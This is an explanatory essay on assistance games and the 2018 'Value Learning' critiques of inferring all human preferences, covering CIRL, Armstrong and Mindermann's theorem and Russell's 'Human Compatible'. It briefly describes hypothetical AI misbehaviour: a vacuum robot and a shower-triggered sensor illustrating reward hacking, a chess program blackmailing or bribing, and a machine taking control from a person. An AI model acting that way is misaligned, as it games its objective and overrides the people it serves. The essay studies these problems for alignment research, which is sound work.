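# Assistance games and the defense of full human preference inference after 2018

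## What is an assistance game, and what would it mean to infer all of a person's preferences?

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a person and a machine that work toward the same goal when only the person knows what the goal is. The machine has to infer the goal, largely from what the person does. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model to address an old problem in artificial intelligence, that people are bad at writing down what they want. If designers reward a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, for example, its best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. In an assistance game, the machine instead has to serve the person's preferences while it is still learning them.

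A robot could plausibly learn in this way how someone takes her coffee. Some researchers had in mind a far broader rule, one that covers everything a person cares about and that a machine much more capable than she is could safely act on. In late 2018, a series of essays argued that a machine cannot infer such a rule from human behavior alone.

The people on the two sides were close colleagues. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a leading AI textbook, set up the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in 2016. Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)*, the main funder's account of its $5.6 million grant, lists Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel among his collaborators. The three of them wrote the 2016 paper with their doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The same document names human inconsistency as a possible research topic, so the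 center was already aware that people make mistakes. Rohin Shah edited the essay series, *Value Learning*, which included his own essays and other people's. He was also a graduate student at Russell's center, as CHAI's *Rohin Shah Featured on AI Alignment Podcast* (2018) records. The series ran on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, just after Shah (2018) announced the site's official launch in *Alignment Newsletter #31*.

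### Reading preferences from behavior

Every morning, a household robot sees Nora make herself coffee or tea. A *reward function*, or utility function, is a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much Nora values it. If she prefers coffee, the rule might give coffee 1 and tea 0, and the reverse if she prefers tea. A *policy* is a full description of what an agent does in every situation. Nora's policy includes what she makes on workdays, when she has a cold, and when the beans have run out. The *planner* is the process in Nora that turns her reward function into her policy, including her slips and bad habits.

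*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behavior, the reverse of planning, which derives behavior from a reward function. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act so as to collect reward.) Andrew Ng and Russell gave the standard statement of the problem in 2000, which is to find the reward function an actor is optimizing, given measurements of the actor's behavior over time. Early algorithms relied on the assumption that the behavior was the best possible for some reward function, and searched for functions that would make it so. Usually many functions meet this condition. A function that gives every drink the same number always does, because any drink Nora makes is then as good as any other.

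Strict optimality also fails at the first slip. Suppose Nora really does prefer coffee, but one morning, half asleep, she drops a teabag in the mug. No reward function that ranks coffee above tea can account for that if she always does what is best. A common repair is *noisy rationality*, also called Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with random errors. As a formula,

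$$P(a \mid s, \theta) = \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'} \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s,a';\theta)\big)}$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ is the situation, and $\theta$ (theta) labels Nora's reward function. $Q$ measures how good the action is under that reward function, including its later consequences. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one, so the probability of an action is proportional to $\exp(\beta Q)$. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably Nora picks the better option. At $\beta = 0$ she picks at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. With $\beta = 2$ and a gap of 1 between the $Q$ values of the two drinks, Nora makes coffee on about 88 percent of mornings and tea on the other 12 percent if she prefers coffee.

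To learn from Nora, the robot starts with a *prior*, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing her act, say 50 percent each for "coffee drinker" and "tea drinker". When she acts, the robot multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of that action under the hypothesis, then rescales the results so they add up to one. These new probabilities are the *posterior*. One morning of coffee raises "coffee drinker" from 50 to 88 percent, and a second raises it to 98. If the teabag morning comes third, the figure drops back to 88. A robot that assumed perfect choice would have ruled out "tea drinker" on the first morning and "coffee drinker" on the third, leaving it with no hypothesis.

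Those percentages depend on $\beta$, but Nora's behavior reveals only the product of $\beta$ and the size of her preference. A gap of 1 with $\beta = 2$ produces the same 88 percent as a gap of one half with $\beta = 4$, so the robot could not tell a strong preference pursued carelessly from a mild one pursued carefully, however many mornings it observed. This would be harmless if the same factor applied to everything Nora does, because multiplying all rewards by one number changes no decision. But if she is careful about some things and careless about others, the robot will misjudge how much of one she would give up for the other. Critics in 2018 based their case on a much more general theorem of this kind.

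### The game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that learns Nora's reward function by watching her should not adopt that function as its own. People's morning behavior often shows that they want coffee, but a robot that learns this should not want coffee for itself. On the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described how such a robot would study a morning routine, then wash its own face and try to drink the coffee. A useful robot would have Nora's coffee ready while she washes her face.

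The solution is to define the robot's objective from the start as reward *for Nora*. Learning then changes only the robot's estimate of what that objective involves. Hadfield-Menell called this a minor tweak, which it is mathematically. He put more weight on another difference. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats the person as if she did not know she was being watched, but someone who knows a robot is learning from her may change what she does in order to teach it.

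Formally, the 2016 paper defines a game between a human, $\mathbf{H}$, and a robot, $\mathbf{R}$, with these parts:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{S}$ | possible states of the world | what is in the cupboard, whether the water is hot |
| $\mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{H}}, \mathcal{A}^{\mathbf{R}}$ | actions open to each player | Nora makes a drink; the robot brews, boils water or waits |
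| $T(s' \mid s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}})$ | probability of the next state, given the present state and both actions | whether a brewed pot is still hot when she comes down |
| $\Theta$ | possible values of the reward parameter $\theta$ | "coffee drinker", "tea drinker" |
| $R(s, a^{\mathbf{H}}, a^{\mathbf{R}}; \theta)$ | the reward, the same for both players | how well the morning goes for Nora |
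| $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ | prior over the starting state and $\theta$, known to both | even odds on coffee and tea |
| $\gamma$ | discount factor between 0 and 1 | how much tomorrow's cup counts today |

Play begins when chance draws a starting state and a value of $\theta$ from $P_0$. Nora sees $\theta$ and the robot does not. At every step both players see the state and choose an action, each sees what the other did, and both receive the same reward. The robot's policy can depend only on the history of states and actions, so the robot cannot simply read the reward off a meter. The best pair of policies is the pair that maximizes

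$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a^{\mathbf{H}}_t, a^{\mathbf{R}}_t; \theta)\right]$$

which is the total reward that Nora can expect, with later rewards discounted.

Suppose the robot starts work before Nora gets up. Brewing the right drink is worth 1 to her and brewing the wrong one is worth 0. Boiling water is worth 0.7 whichever drink she wants, because it saves her part of the work. If the robot thinks she is equally likely to want either drink, brewing coffee has an expected value of 0.5, so it boils water. After it has seen her make coffee once, brewing coffee has an expected value of 0.88, so it brews coffee. The robot's earlier caution follows from its uncertainty and from the fact that only Nora's reward counts, without anyone having programmed it.

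Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's behavior depends only on the present state and its current belief about $\theta$, so that belief is all the robot needs to remember. This turns a planning problem for two players into a problem for one planner who cannot see part of the state. The one-planner problem is still hard, but exponentially easier than the general two-player problem. The result assumes that Nora and the robot can coordinate perfectly before she learns what she wants, and the researchers concede that programming both players this way is infeasible in reality.

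The robot's belief also depends on more than what it sees. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), which uses essentially the same definition ten years later, stresses that an action carries information only relative to the person's entire policy. If Nora makes tea whenever the coffee beans have run out, the robot learns nothing about her tastes from seeing her make tea on a morning without beans. To learn from one action, the robot needs a model of what she would have done if her preferences had been different. If that model is wrong, the robot will draw wrong conclusions no matter how long it watches her.

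Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, calls this the base case of assistance games. It has one person and one robot, and the person knows the parameter $\theta$ from the start, and it never changes. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference differ from round to round, although the whole sequence has to be settled before play begins. The assumption that Nora knows $\theta$ is easy to accept when she is choosing between coffee and tea, but it is much stronger when $\theta$ stands for everything she values.

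### Narrow and ambitious value learning

The definition doesn't limit how much $\theta$ can describe. In the kitchen example, it has two possible values. *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with about $10^{400}$, too many to list, but all of them are goals within a single test environment. $\theta$ could also stand for Nora's *complete preferences*, meaning her ranking of all possible futures rather than her wishes about one task. These cases differ more in the scope of what $\theta$ describes than in how many values it can take.

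Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, drew the distinction between narrow and ambitious learners in a 2015 essay, *Ambitious vs narrow value learning*, which Shah reprinted in the Forum series. A narrow learner learns a person's subgoals, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday. An ambitious learner learns her preferences over very long-term outcomes. It could keep pursuing her goals after her death, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. Over months and years, it might also pursue subgoals that look nothing like hers if they served her deeper aims better.

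A narrow kitchen robot learns that Nora wants coffee at seven and no grinder noise while the baby is asleep. An ambitious robot has to learn why she wants the coffee. She drinks it to be alert for her work and her children, and her reasons for that depend on her views about what a good life is and what she owes to strangers and people not yet born. Such a robot might conclude that she would be better off without coffee and stop making it. She would eventually be grateful if it had inferred her values correctly, but if it had not, a capable machine would be working against her.

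In *What is narrow value learning?*, Shah defined narrow value learning a little differently, as any learning that produces the behavior people want in some limited domain, without guaranteeing it in unfamiliar circumstances. This includes imitation, which doesn't require an explicit model of anyone's values. Under this definition, narrowness is also a matter of degree. A program that learns which foods someone likes is very narrow, while one that learns her life goals and helps her achieve them is very general. *Ambitious value learning*, in the sense relevant to the 2018 dispute, means inferring from human behavior a utility function that is safe for a powerful machine to maximize.

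The ambitious version is attractive because it could do better than people do. A robot that copies Nora can at most match her, as Shah notes. To improve on her choices, it has to distinguish the acts that express her values from those that are mistakes. Suppose she drinks a third cup of coffee at ten every night and then lies awake until three. She may value the late cup more than the sleep, or she may value the sleep more and keep forgetting what coffee does to her. The robot observes the same behavior in both cases, but it should brew the coffee in the first and offer decaf in the second. Assuming noisy rationality doesn't help, because that model treats errors as random, and Nora's mistake, if it is one, recurs every night. A robot that relied on it would take each cup as further evidence that she values the coffee more.

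A robot with a narrow task can be useful despite this ambiguity. It brews what she asks for, and she is no worse off than she was without the robot. But a robot meant to infer all of her preferences has to resolve the ambiguity correctly, even in situations that no one has faced before. Shah points out that people have not yet developed the criteria by which they would judge such situations.

The first of the three principles in Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as he restates it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, makes the realization of human preferences the machine's only objective. This is an ambitious objective, but the machine can pursue it without knowing all of those preferences. In an assistance game, the reward can depend on all of Nora's preferences even if the robot never becomes certain what they are. Russell himself called building machines that know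 exactly what people want an unattainable goal in an October 2026 interview, which InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) summarized in Ukrainian.

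## Why did critics in 2018 think full preference inference would fail?

In the first part of *Value Learning*, his 2018 series, Shah asks whether a machine could infer a utility function that would be safe to maximize. He assumes it has unlimited computing power and data about people, including what they would do in situations that never arose. Shah wrote the first and last of the six essays in this part, and between them he arranged four older posts by other researchers to form a single argument. In the University of Cambridge's *Ambitious Value Learning* (2019), the notice for a reading group on the essays, the speaker called their target, learning all of human values, the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety.

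### Doing better than people

The argument starts from Christiano's essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Christiano supposed we had a complete lookup table for a person, listing what she would do next after any sequence of things she might see and hear. He asked for a method that takes this table and returns any reasonable approximation of what she wants. He called this the easy version of the problem because nobody has to collect data or worry about computing time, and he thought it was wide open.

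The table helps little because it predicts everything Nora does, including mistakes like her late-night coffee. A machine needs a model of her mistakes to determine which entries to overrule, so Christiano called that model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought. Researchers normally improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but accuracy can't help them choose among models of her mistakes because every entry in the table is already a correct prediction.

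In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, Shah argued against settling for machines that merely imitate people, because if safe methods can't exceed human performance, people will have strong economic incentives to use unsafe methods that do.

Christiano found research on inferring goals particularly promising. He thought it could work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. The error models of the time mostly added random noise to good decisions, whereas human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If someone found a principled answer to what the brain is optimizing, he expected it to be something like "reproductive success", which nobody wants a machine to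 maximize for them. He also thought cognitive science might show that the question was badly posed.

### One policy, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that a machine cannot learn both Nora's mistakes and her values from the same data without further assumptions. Stuart Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sören Mindermann at the Vector Institute in Toronto.

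They assume that the machine already knows the person's policy, written $\dot\pi$, perfectly. A planner $p$ turns a reward function $R$, with values between −1 and 1, into a policy. A pair $(p, R)$ is *compatible* with the person if

$$p(R) = \dot\pi$$

that is, if someone with that planner and that reward function would behave exactly as the person does. The machine's task is to find the right compatible pair.

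Suppose Nora makes coffee when she is awake, but tea when she is half asleep, because the teabags are next to the kettle. All five pairs in this table are compatible with what she does.

| Planner | Reward function | What a robot maximizing that reward would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable: the better drink when awake, the nearest one when half asleep | coffee 1, tea 0 | coffee every morning |
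| Negated: the worse drink when awake, the nearest one when half asleep | coffee −1, tea 0 | tea every morning |
| Indifferent: Nora's actual choices, whatever the reward function | 0 for everything | anything at all |
| Greedy: whatever has the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever Nora actually does, 0 for anything else | coffee when she is awake, tea when she is half asleep |
| Anti-greedy: whatever has the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever Nora actually does, 0 for anything else | tea when she is awake, coffee when she is half asleep |

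Most people would accept the first row. The second describes a tea lover who reliably picks the drink she likes less. In the third, Nora wants nothing and acts mechanically. In the fourth, she never makes a mistake, so the teabag was exactly what she wanted, and in the fifth, everything she does is a mistake.

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 generalizes the table. For every policy $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is a planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. To prove this, let $p$ be the planner that returns $\pi$ whatever reward function it receives. So Nora's behavior doesn't rule out any reward function. The second half of the theorem is that for any planner that can produce $\pi$, some reward function makes it do so. Both halves are trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say.

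The robot in the earlier kitchen example still seemed to learn Nora's taste within a few mornings. It managed this only because its designers had given it a single planner, noisy rationality. In terms of probability, what a policy reveals about a reward function depends on

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

and the last factor, the prior over planners, has to come from somewhere other than the behavior. Suppose the designers give even odds to two planners, one that usually picks the better drink and one that usually picks the worse. Morning after morning of coffee then fits a coffee lover who chooses well and a tea lover who chooses badly equally well, and the probability that Nora prefers coffee stays at 50 percent forever. If the designers give the bad chooser only a 1 percent prior, the probability climbs toward 99 percent and stops there. The designers' opinion sets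 that ceiling, and no number of further mornings can raise it.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an added premise. They call the premises a machine would need *normative assumptions*. These define what counts as a value or a mistake, and observation alone cannot supply them.

In the post that Shah reprinted, Armstrong gave an example in which the observer knows the agent's entire program. The agent keeps pressing one button. If an outsider presses a control button, the agent switches to pressing a second button, and another press of the control switches it back. The same program fits three different accounts of what the agent wants. The agent may always want to press the first button, in which case the control works like coercive brain surgery. It may always want to press the second, in which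 case the control frees it from some tiresome obligation. Or the control may change what the agent enjoys.

### Why more observation does not help

Researchers had known since Ng and Russell's work in 2000 that the same behavior can fit many reward functions, and they had made progress on the problem. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) sorted the ambiguity into two kinds. Representational ambiguity is mostly a harmless matter of units. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four outcomes lead to the same choices as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. It also covers the constant reward function, which fits any behavior. Experimental ambiguity arises when the situation doesn't let the person reveal a preference. A robot that watches Nora in a kitchen without coffee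 cannot learn whether she prefers coffee to tea.

Experimental ambiguity can be resolved by observing behavior in different environments. Amin and Singh proved that a learner that can choose the environments freely, and sees optimal behavior in each, can recover any reward function except a constant one as fully as is theoretically possible. The number of environments it needs grows only logarithmically. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also used multiple tasks to resolve the ambiguity. It noted that the original assistance game left the ambiguity unresolved because it had only one environment, and suggested combining the two approaches.

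None of this resolves Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity. Amin and Singh's guarantee assumes that the person behaves optimally in every environment, which is why each new kitchen rules out some reward functions. If the planner is also unknown, a tea lover who always picks the drink she likes less will act the same in the new kitchen as a coffee lover who always picks the one she likes more. Armstrong and Mindermann's machine is also given what the person would do in every situation from the start, so further observation would add nothing.

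The ambiguity would be harmless if all the compatible reward functions recommended roughly the same actions. They do not, and a second result puts a number on the possible damage. The *regret* of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy available. For any policy $\pi$ that the machine might follow,

$$\max_{R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',\, R}\ \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

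so even the most careful policy risks at least half the regret of the worst one.

The proof pairs each reward function $R$, which gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each of $t$ steps, with its mirror image, $1 - R$. Let $M$ and $m$ be the highest and lowest totals that any policy can reach under $R$. A policy that totals $G$ under $R$ totals $t - G$ under $1 - R$, where the best possible total is $t - m$. Its regret is $M - G$ under $R$ and $G - m$ under $1 - R$. These add up to $M - m$ for every policy, so one of them is at least half of $M - m$. Choosing the reward function with the largest gap between $M$ and $m$ gives the bound.

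The robot serves Nora one drink, which is worth 1 if it is the one she wants and 0 if not, so the largest possible regret is 1. If the robot flips a coin to choose, its expected regret is one half, whichever drink she wants. No strategy has a better worst case, and a robot that chooses coffee outright risks a regret of 1.

Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which proved it for machines that receive a faulty reward signal. In one of the paper's examples, standing in the shower short-circuits a house robot's reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. Without further information, the robot cannot tell whether the reading for the shower or the one for baking cakes is false. In another example, a robot in an assistance game keeps misinterpreting one of its supervisor's actions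 and comes to overvalue the situation in which the action occurs.

The bound is a worst case over every possible reward function, including ones that nobody would reasonably attribute to Nora. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that such a bleak result is unsurprising when they assume nothing about the planner. A peer reviewer for the machine learning conference NIPS (2018) found little new in this part of the paper and advised them to emphasize the part about simplicity, which the reviewer considered the real contribution.

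### Why simplicity does not settle it

An obvious objection is that four of the table's rows are implausible. Endlessly many theories fit any set of data, and scientists prefer the simple ones. Perhaps a machine could apply the same rule, known as Occam's razor, and reject the explanation that the person loves tea but always chooses wrongly.

To test this idea, Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. They then showed how cheaply one can build the bad pairs. Start with the shortest program that produces any compatible pair at all. Add an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, and the program now produces Nora's policy. From there, a few more symbols are enough for each of the three degenerate pairs:

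1. For the indifferent pair, wrap the policy in a planner that ignores its input, and set all rewards to 0.
2. For the greedy pair, give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does, and add a planner that searches for the highest reward.
3. For the anti-greedy pair, do the same and put a minus sign in front of both parts.

All three degenerate pairs are therefore at most $c$ symbols longer than the shortest compatible pair, whichever pair that is. Here $c$ is the largest number of extra symbols one is willing to call small.

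The negated pair is even easier to construct. Let $-p$ be the planner that treats any reward function $R$ as $p$ would treat $-R$, so that $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R)$, because the two minus signs cancel. If the reasonable pair $(\dot p, \dot R)$ fits Nora's behavior, so does $(-\dot p, -\dot R)$, and its complexity is about the same. In the kitchen example, this means replacing "better" with "worse" in the planner's description and changing coffee's reward from 1 to −1. Favoring short descriptions therefore isn't a reliable way to distinguish Nora's values from their exact opposite.

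The proofs of these two results assume a "reasonable" programming language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one in which the conversions above are short. They need this condition because the length of a program depends on the language. One could invent a language in which the single symbol "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of symbols. Ordinary programming languages seem to qualify as reasonable, since searching for the highest reward takes little more than a loop. But there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language, and how low $c$ has to be is a matter of intuition.

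The remaining claim, that the reasonable pair is *more* complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture, as they acknowledge. It matters because a pair can be close to the minimum complexity and still be much less probable than a slightly simpler one. A simplicity prior typically halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of length. If the reasonable pair were ten bits shorter than the indifferent one, it would start out about a thousand times as probable, and Occam's razor would favor it.

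Armstrong and Mindermann give three arguments for the conjecture. First, a reasonable pair has to contain a lot of detail about human error. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A planner that captures this has to specify how strong the effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about which behavior is rational. Americans and Indians explain the same acts differently, and individuals change their answers when a case is presented differently. A decomposition of Nora's behavior would therefore include facts about whoever made it. Third, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method without finding one.

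The first argument is weaker than it looks. It shows that the reasonable pair is complicated, but Nora's policy is enormously complicated too. The argument would have to show that the pair is longer than the shortest program for her behavior, and that program might well work by computing what she does from her wants and habits. The second argument addresses this comparison more directly. Someone who knew everything Nora would ever do would still have to decide which of her acts are mistakes, and unless there is a short rule for deciding, the decisions add to the pair's length. The third argument is evidence that no such rule exists, though, as Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge, it isn't proof. The case against the negated pair doesn't depend on any of these arguments, because even if the reasonable pair were the simplest of all, its opposite would be only slightly more complex.

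Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann sketch why measures that also count running time leave the problem in place. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favors the indifferent pair, whose rewards are all 0, and limiting the planner alone favors the greedy pair. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but a combination that uses one degenerate pair in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet the requirement. In his note on Armstrong's post, Shah found the proof suggestive but wrote that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to every technique that machine learning researchers use to favor simple models.

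### "No reason for despair"

Armstrong and Mindermann thought it might still be possible to infer preferences. They had shown that simplicity is too weak an assumption, and earlier work had shown that noisy rationality is too strong, but they wrote that "this is no reason for despair" because there is a lot of room between the two. People constantly judge what others want and when they are mistaken, and these judgments often agree. Since the theorem applies to people as much as to machines, people must share some normative assumptions that they did not get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped to find a minimal set of these assumptions, build it into a machine and let the machine learn the rest from data.

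One source of such assumptions could be the way a person arrives at a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a bet. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to her opponent and want to flatter him by losing. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites, but both are consistent with her call. An observer could distinguish them by her reasoning. She wants the money if she decides by calculating the odds from the cards, and she wants to flatter him if she decides by reading his confident manner and expects to lose. However, the observer would need to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and which represent the opponent, and working that out is itself a hard problem.

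Readers of Armstrong's post wondered whether a much simpler approach would work. One pointed out that people who pick up a kitchen knife generally make a sandwich rather than stab themselves, which is already evidence against a reward function with all the signs reversed. Armstrong agreed that any particular bad reward function is easy to reject, but said that many others would pass the same test and still be simpler than the right one. He argued that anyone who added enough examples to exclude them all would in effect have written the right reward function by hand. The reader wasn't convinced, and neither of them had a proof. Armstrong added that he wanted to find a way around his own result, not abandon inverse reinforcement learning.

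Even a correct decomposition would create a problem. Suppose a machine knows exactly what Nora values and how often she fails to get it. By her own values, she would do better if the machine made her choices for her, or changed her so that she chose perfectly. A machine that maximizes her reward function therefore has a reason to take control away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to the formalism, which has no concept of a person's self-determination unless the reward function somehow includes it.

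### Writing the mistakes down by hand

The next two essays in the series explain why a model of human error that is only partly right can still lead a machine badly astray. This matters because researchers could supply the assumptions a machine needs by drawing on the many biases psychologists have catalogued. A model that includes some of these biases should beat one that assumes perfect choice, but it would still be only partly right.

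A model is *misspecified* if none of the hypotheses it allows is true. Steinhardt illustrated this in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* with a straight line fitted to points on a curve. The line can fit one stretch of the curve well, but a different stretch would have produced a very different line. Collecting more points doesn't help, because no straight line matches the curve.

The problem gets worse when the quantity of interest is never observed. Steinhardt's example is a model that infers how much shoppers value various drinks from what they buy. If people prefer cold drinks on warm days but the data do not include the temperature, the model might attribute the effect to something else that varies with the weather. It might also conclude that shoppers care less about the difference between drinks than they do, because weaker preferences would explain why their choices look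 random. Its predictions could remain good on similar data even if the variable labeled "the utility function" does not match what people value.

Steinhardt and Evans then applied this to inverse reinforcement learning. Some of their cases depend on what a person knows. In one, someone walks to a cafe that turns out to be closed. If the machine assumes she knew the opening hours, it will conclude that she wanted a walk. In another, someone keeps forgetting his passwords, and the machine infers that he likes resetting them.

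Their main example is a small simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, which lowers her utility by 1, or put it off, and she puts it off until the last possible day. One machine is built on the assumption that she chooses optimally apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to finishing being worth less to her than the effort. When she finishes, it attributes her choices mostly to noise, and its estimate returns to roughly where it began. A second machine does better because its designers thought of the right bias in advance. It allows for the possibility that Alice discounts hyperbolically, giving immediate effort and rewards far more weight than those even slightly later, and it never assigns a high probability to her not caring about the task.

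If a machine selects models only by predictive accuracy, it can reject a model that includes the right bias in favor of a worse one. Suppose a person spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her correctly 99 percent of the time. A model that includes her goal could be right every day, but a few small errors would bring its accuracy below 99 percent, and the machine would then choose the model that gets her values wrong. If a shortcut to the goal appeared, that model would predict that she would continue the boring work.

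Steinhardt had proposed remedying such failures by judging a model on its predictions across many hypothetical situations, not just the ones in the data. That would catch the mistake about boring work, but his essay with Evans described a case it would miss. Bob is a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a treatment existed that worked for everyone. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behavior correctly in both real and hypothetical situations. People may still judge, from what they know about addiction, that he is addicted and does not value smoking. Steinhardt and Evans could see no way to turn that knowledge into a test of predictions. They mentioned a partial solution, giving more weight to what people choose after long reflection, but they thought that turning this into a safe and practical algorithm remained a challenge.

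Bob's case raises the same problem as Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Better data and tests can correct many wrong predictions about what people will do, but someone still has to decide what counts as a mistake.

### What Shah proposed instead

Shah did not claim that these essays prove ambitious value learning impossible, and *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists ways it might still work, each of which supplies a missing assumption. Researchers could specify a bias exactly, as in the second model of Alice, or try to learn the biases under weaker assumptions. They could study the structure of the planner, which for people means studying the brain. They could assume that what people say about their values should mostly agree with what they do, and write rules for when it doesn't. They could also ask people how they want to live while working out their values, then learn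 from the lives those people choose. Shah treated this too as a model of mistakes, in which people may be wrong about nearly everything except how they want to live in the meantime.

A different approach tolerates a slightly wrong utility function by maximizing it less hard. A *quantilizer*, for instance, ranks the available actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top few percent, so a single badly overrated action is less likely to be chosen. His list of solutions did not include uncertainty over utility functions, because a machine that had learned all it could would still maximize one function, the average of those it had not ruled out.

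Shah then questioned why a machine should need such a function at all. According to a common argument, people cannot exploit a machine far more intelligent than they are, and anything nobody can exploit must behave as if it maximized expected utility, so people can influence only which utility function it has. Shah thought this argument was empty, because *any* behavior maximizes some utility function. The greedy pair in the table illustrates this, since whatever Nora does is optimal under a function that rewards her for doing it. So nothing in the mathematics requires people to build a machine that single-mindedly pursues a fixed goal. Shah still expected that people might choose to build one, and thought the usual dangers would then apply.

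Shah closed the series in February 2019 by recommending a look at other designs. A machine could try to do what people currently want and accept their corrections. It could learn the norms people follow and respect them while carrying out a task. Many limited AI services could keep one another in check. Machines could also use narrow value learning, the subject of the series' third part, to learn people's goals in particular domains and help with research and decisions there. Shah emphasized continual feedback most, because a machine has to keep using information about people to produce good results over the long run. Ambitious value learning might instead infer a function once and then extrapolate from it in ways nobody would have wanted.

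Shah presented these conclusions as impressions and guessed that many researchers would disagree with how strongly he put them. He also did not think that giving up on a single utility function would eliminate the problem of mistakes. Any machine that learns from people has to assume something about how their feedback relates to what they want, and he proposed asking what that assumption is for every approach to alignment.

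## What did Human Compatible keep as the goal, and how did Russell answer the critics?

*Human Compatible* came out in October 2019, eight months after Shah closed his series, and kept the goal at full scope. Shah (2019) quoted its three principles in a special issue of his *Alignment Newsletter*: a machine's only objective is to realize human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its information about them ultimately comes from human behavior. The assistance game puts these principles into mathematical form.

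Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) described learning more about people's preferences as the machines' only goal, but that differs from Russell's objective. A robot built only to learn Nora's tastes might serve her something strange every morning to see her reaction. Russell's robot would do so only if what it learned would benefit her enough to make up for a bad cup.

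Russell used "preferences" to mean a person's entire preference structure. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast* (2019), he called a request for coffee "just a little local manifestation" of that structure and said the machine's purpose was to help realize all of it. Suppose a passenger asks a self-driving car to take him to the airport, and then a hospital calls to say that his child has been run over. A car that treated the airport as its objective would keep driving there. No designer could list every such exception in advance, so the car has to infer them from what the passenger cares about in general. Russell therefore treats a request, like any other behavior, as evidence about preferences.

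According to the magazine article *AI and Uncertainty*, Russell's original idea, which came to him while he was listening to Samuel Barber's *Agnus Dei*, was that the purpose of AI was "in some sense the aggregate quality of human experience". In *Human Compatible* he refers instead to preferences, which can also cover things a person will never experience, such as what happens to her grandchildren after her death.

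### Why Russell rejected fixed objectives

AI is usually built on what Russell calls the *standard model*, in which people specify an objective and the machine optimizes it. He thinks the field copied this from the idea that a person is intelligent if her actions achieve her goals. Economics, statistics and control theory rest on the same idea. The standard model works in a laboratory, where designers who chose a bad objective can reset the machine and try again.

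Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the fourth edition of their textbook, explains why this fails outside the laboratory. A car whose only goal is safety should never leave the garage. A chess program that could act beyond the board might blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to make rustling noises while the opponent is thinking. Both machines would be pursuing their objectives competently, and greater intelligence would make the results worse. As a real-world example, Russell argued that social media algorithms built to maximize clicks had learned to push users toward extreme views because people with such views click more predictably, though he cited no measurements for this on the podcast.

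His alternative includes the standard model as the special case in which the machine knows the objective perfectly. When more evidence is available, an uncertain machine goes wrong if it averages the reward functions it considers possible and maximizes the average. Russell has conceded the objection that uncertainty changes nothing, but only for uncertainty that no evidence could ever resolve. Shah had made a similar point about machines that have learned all they can.

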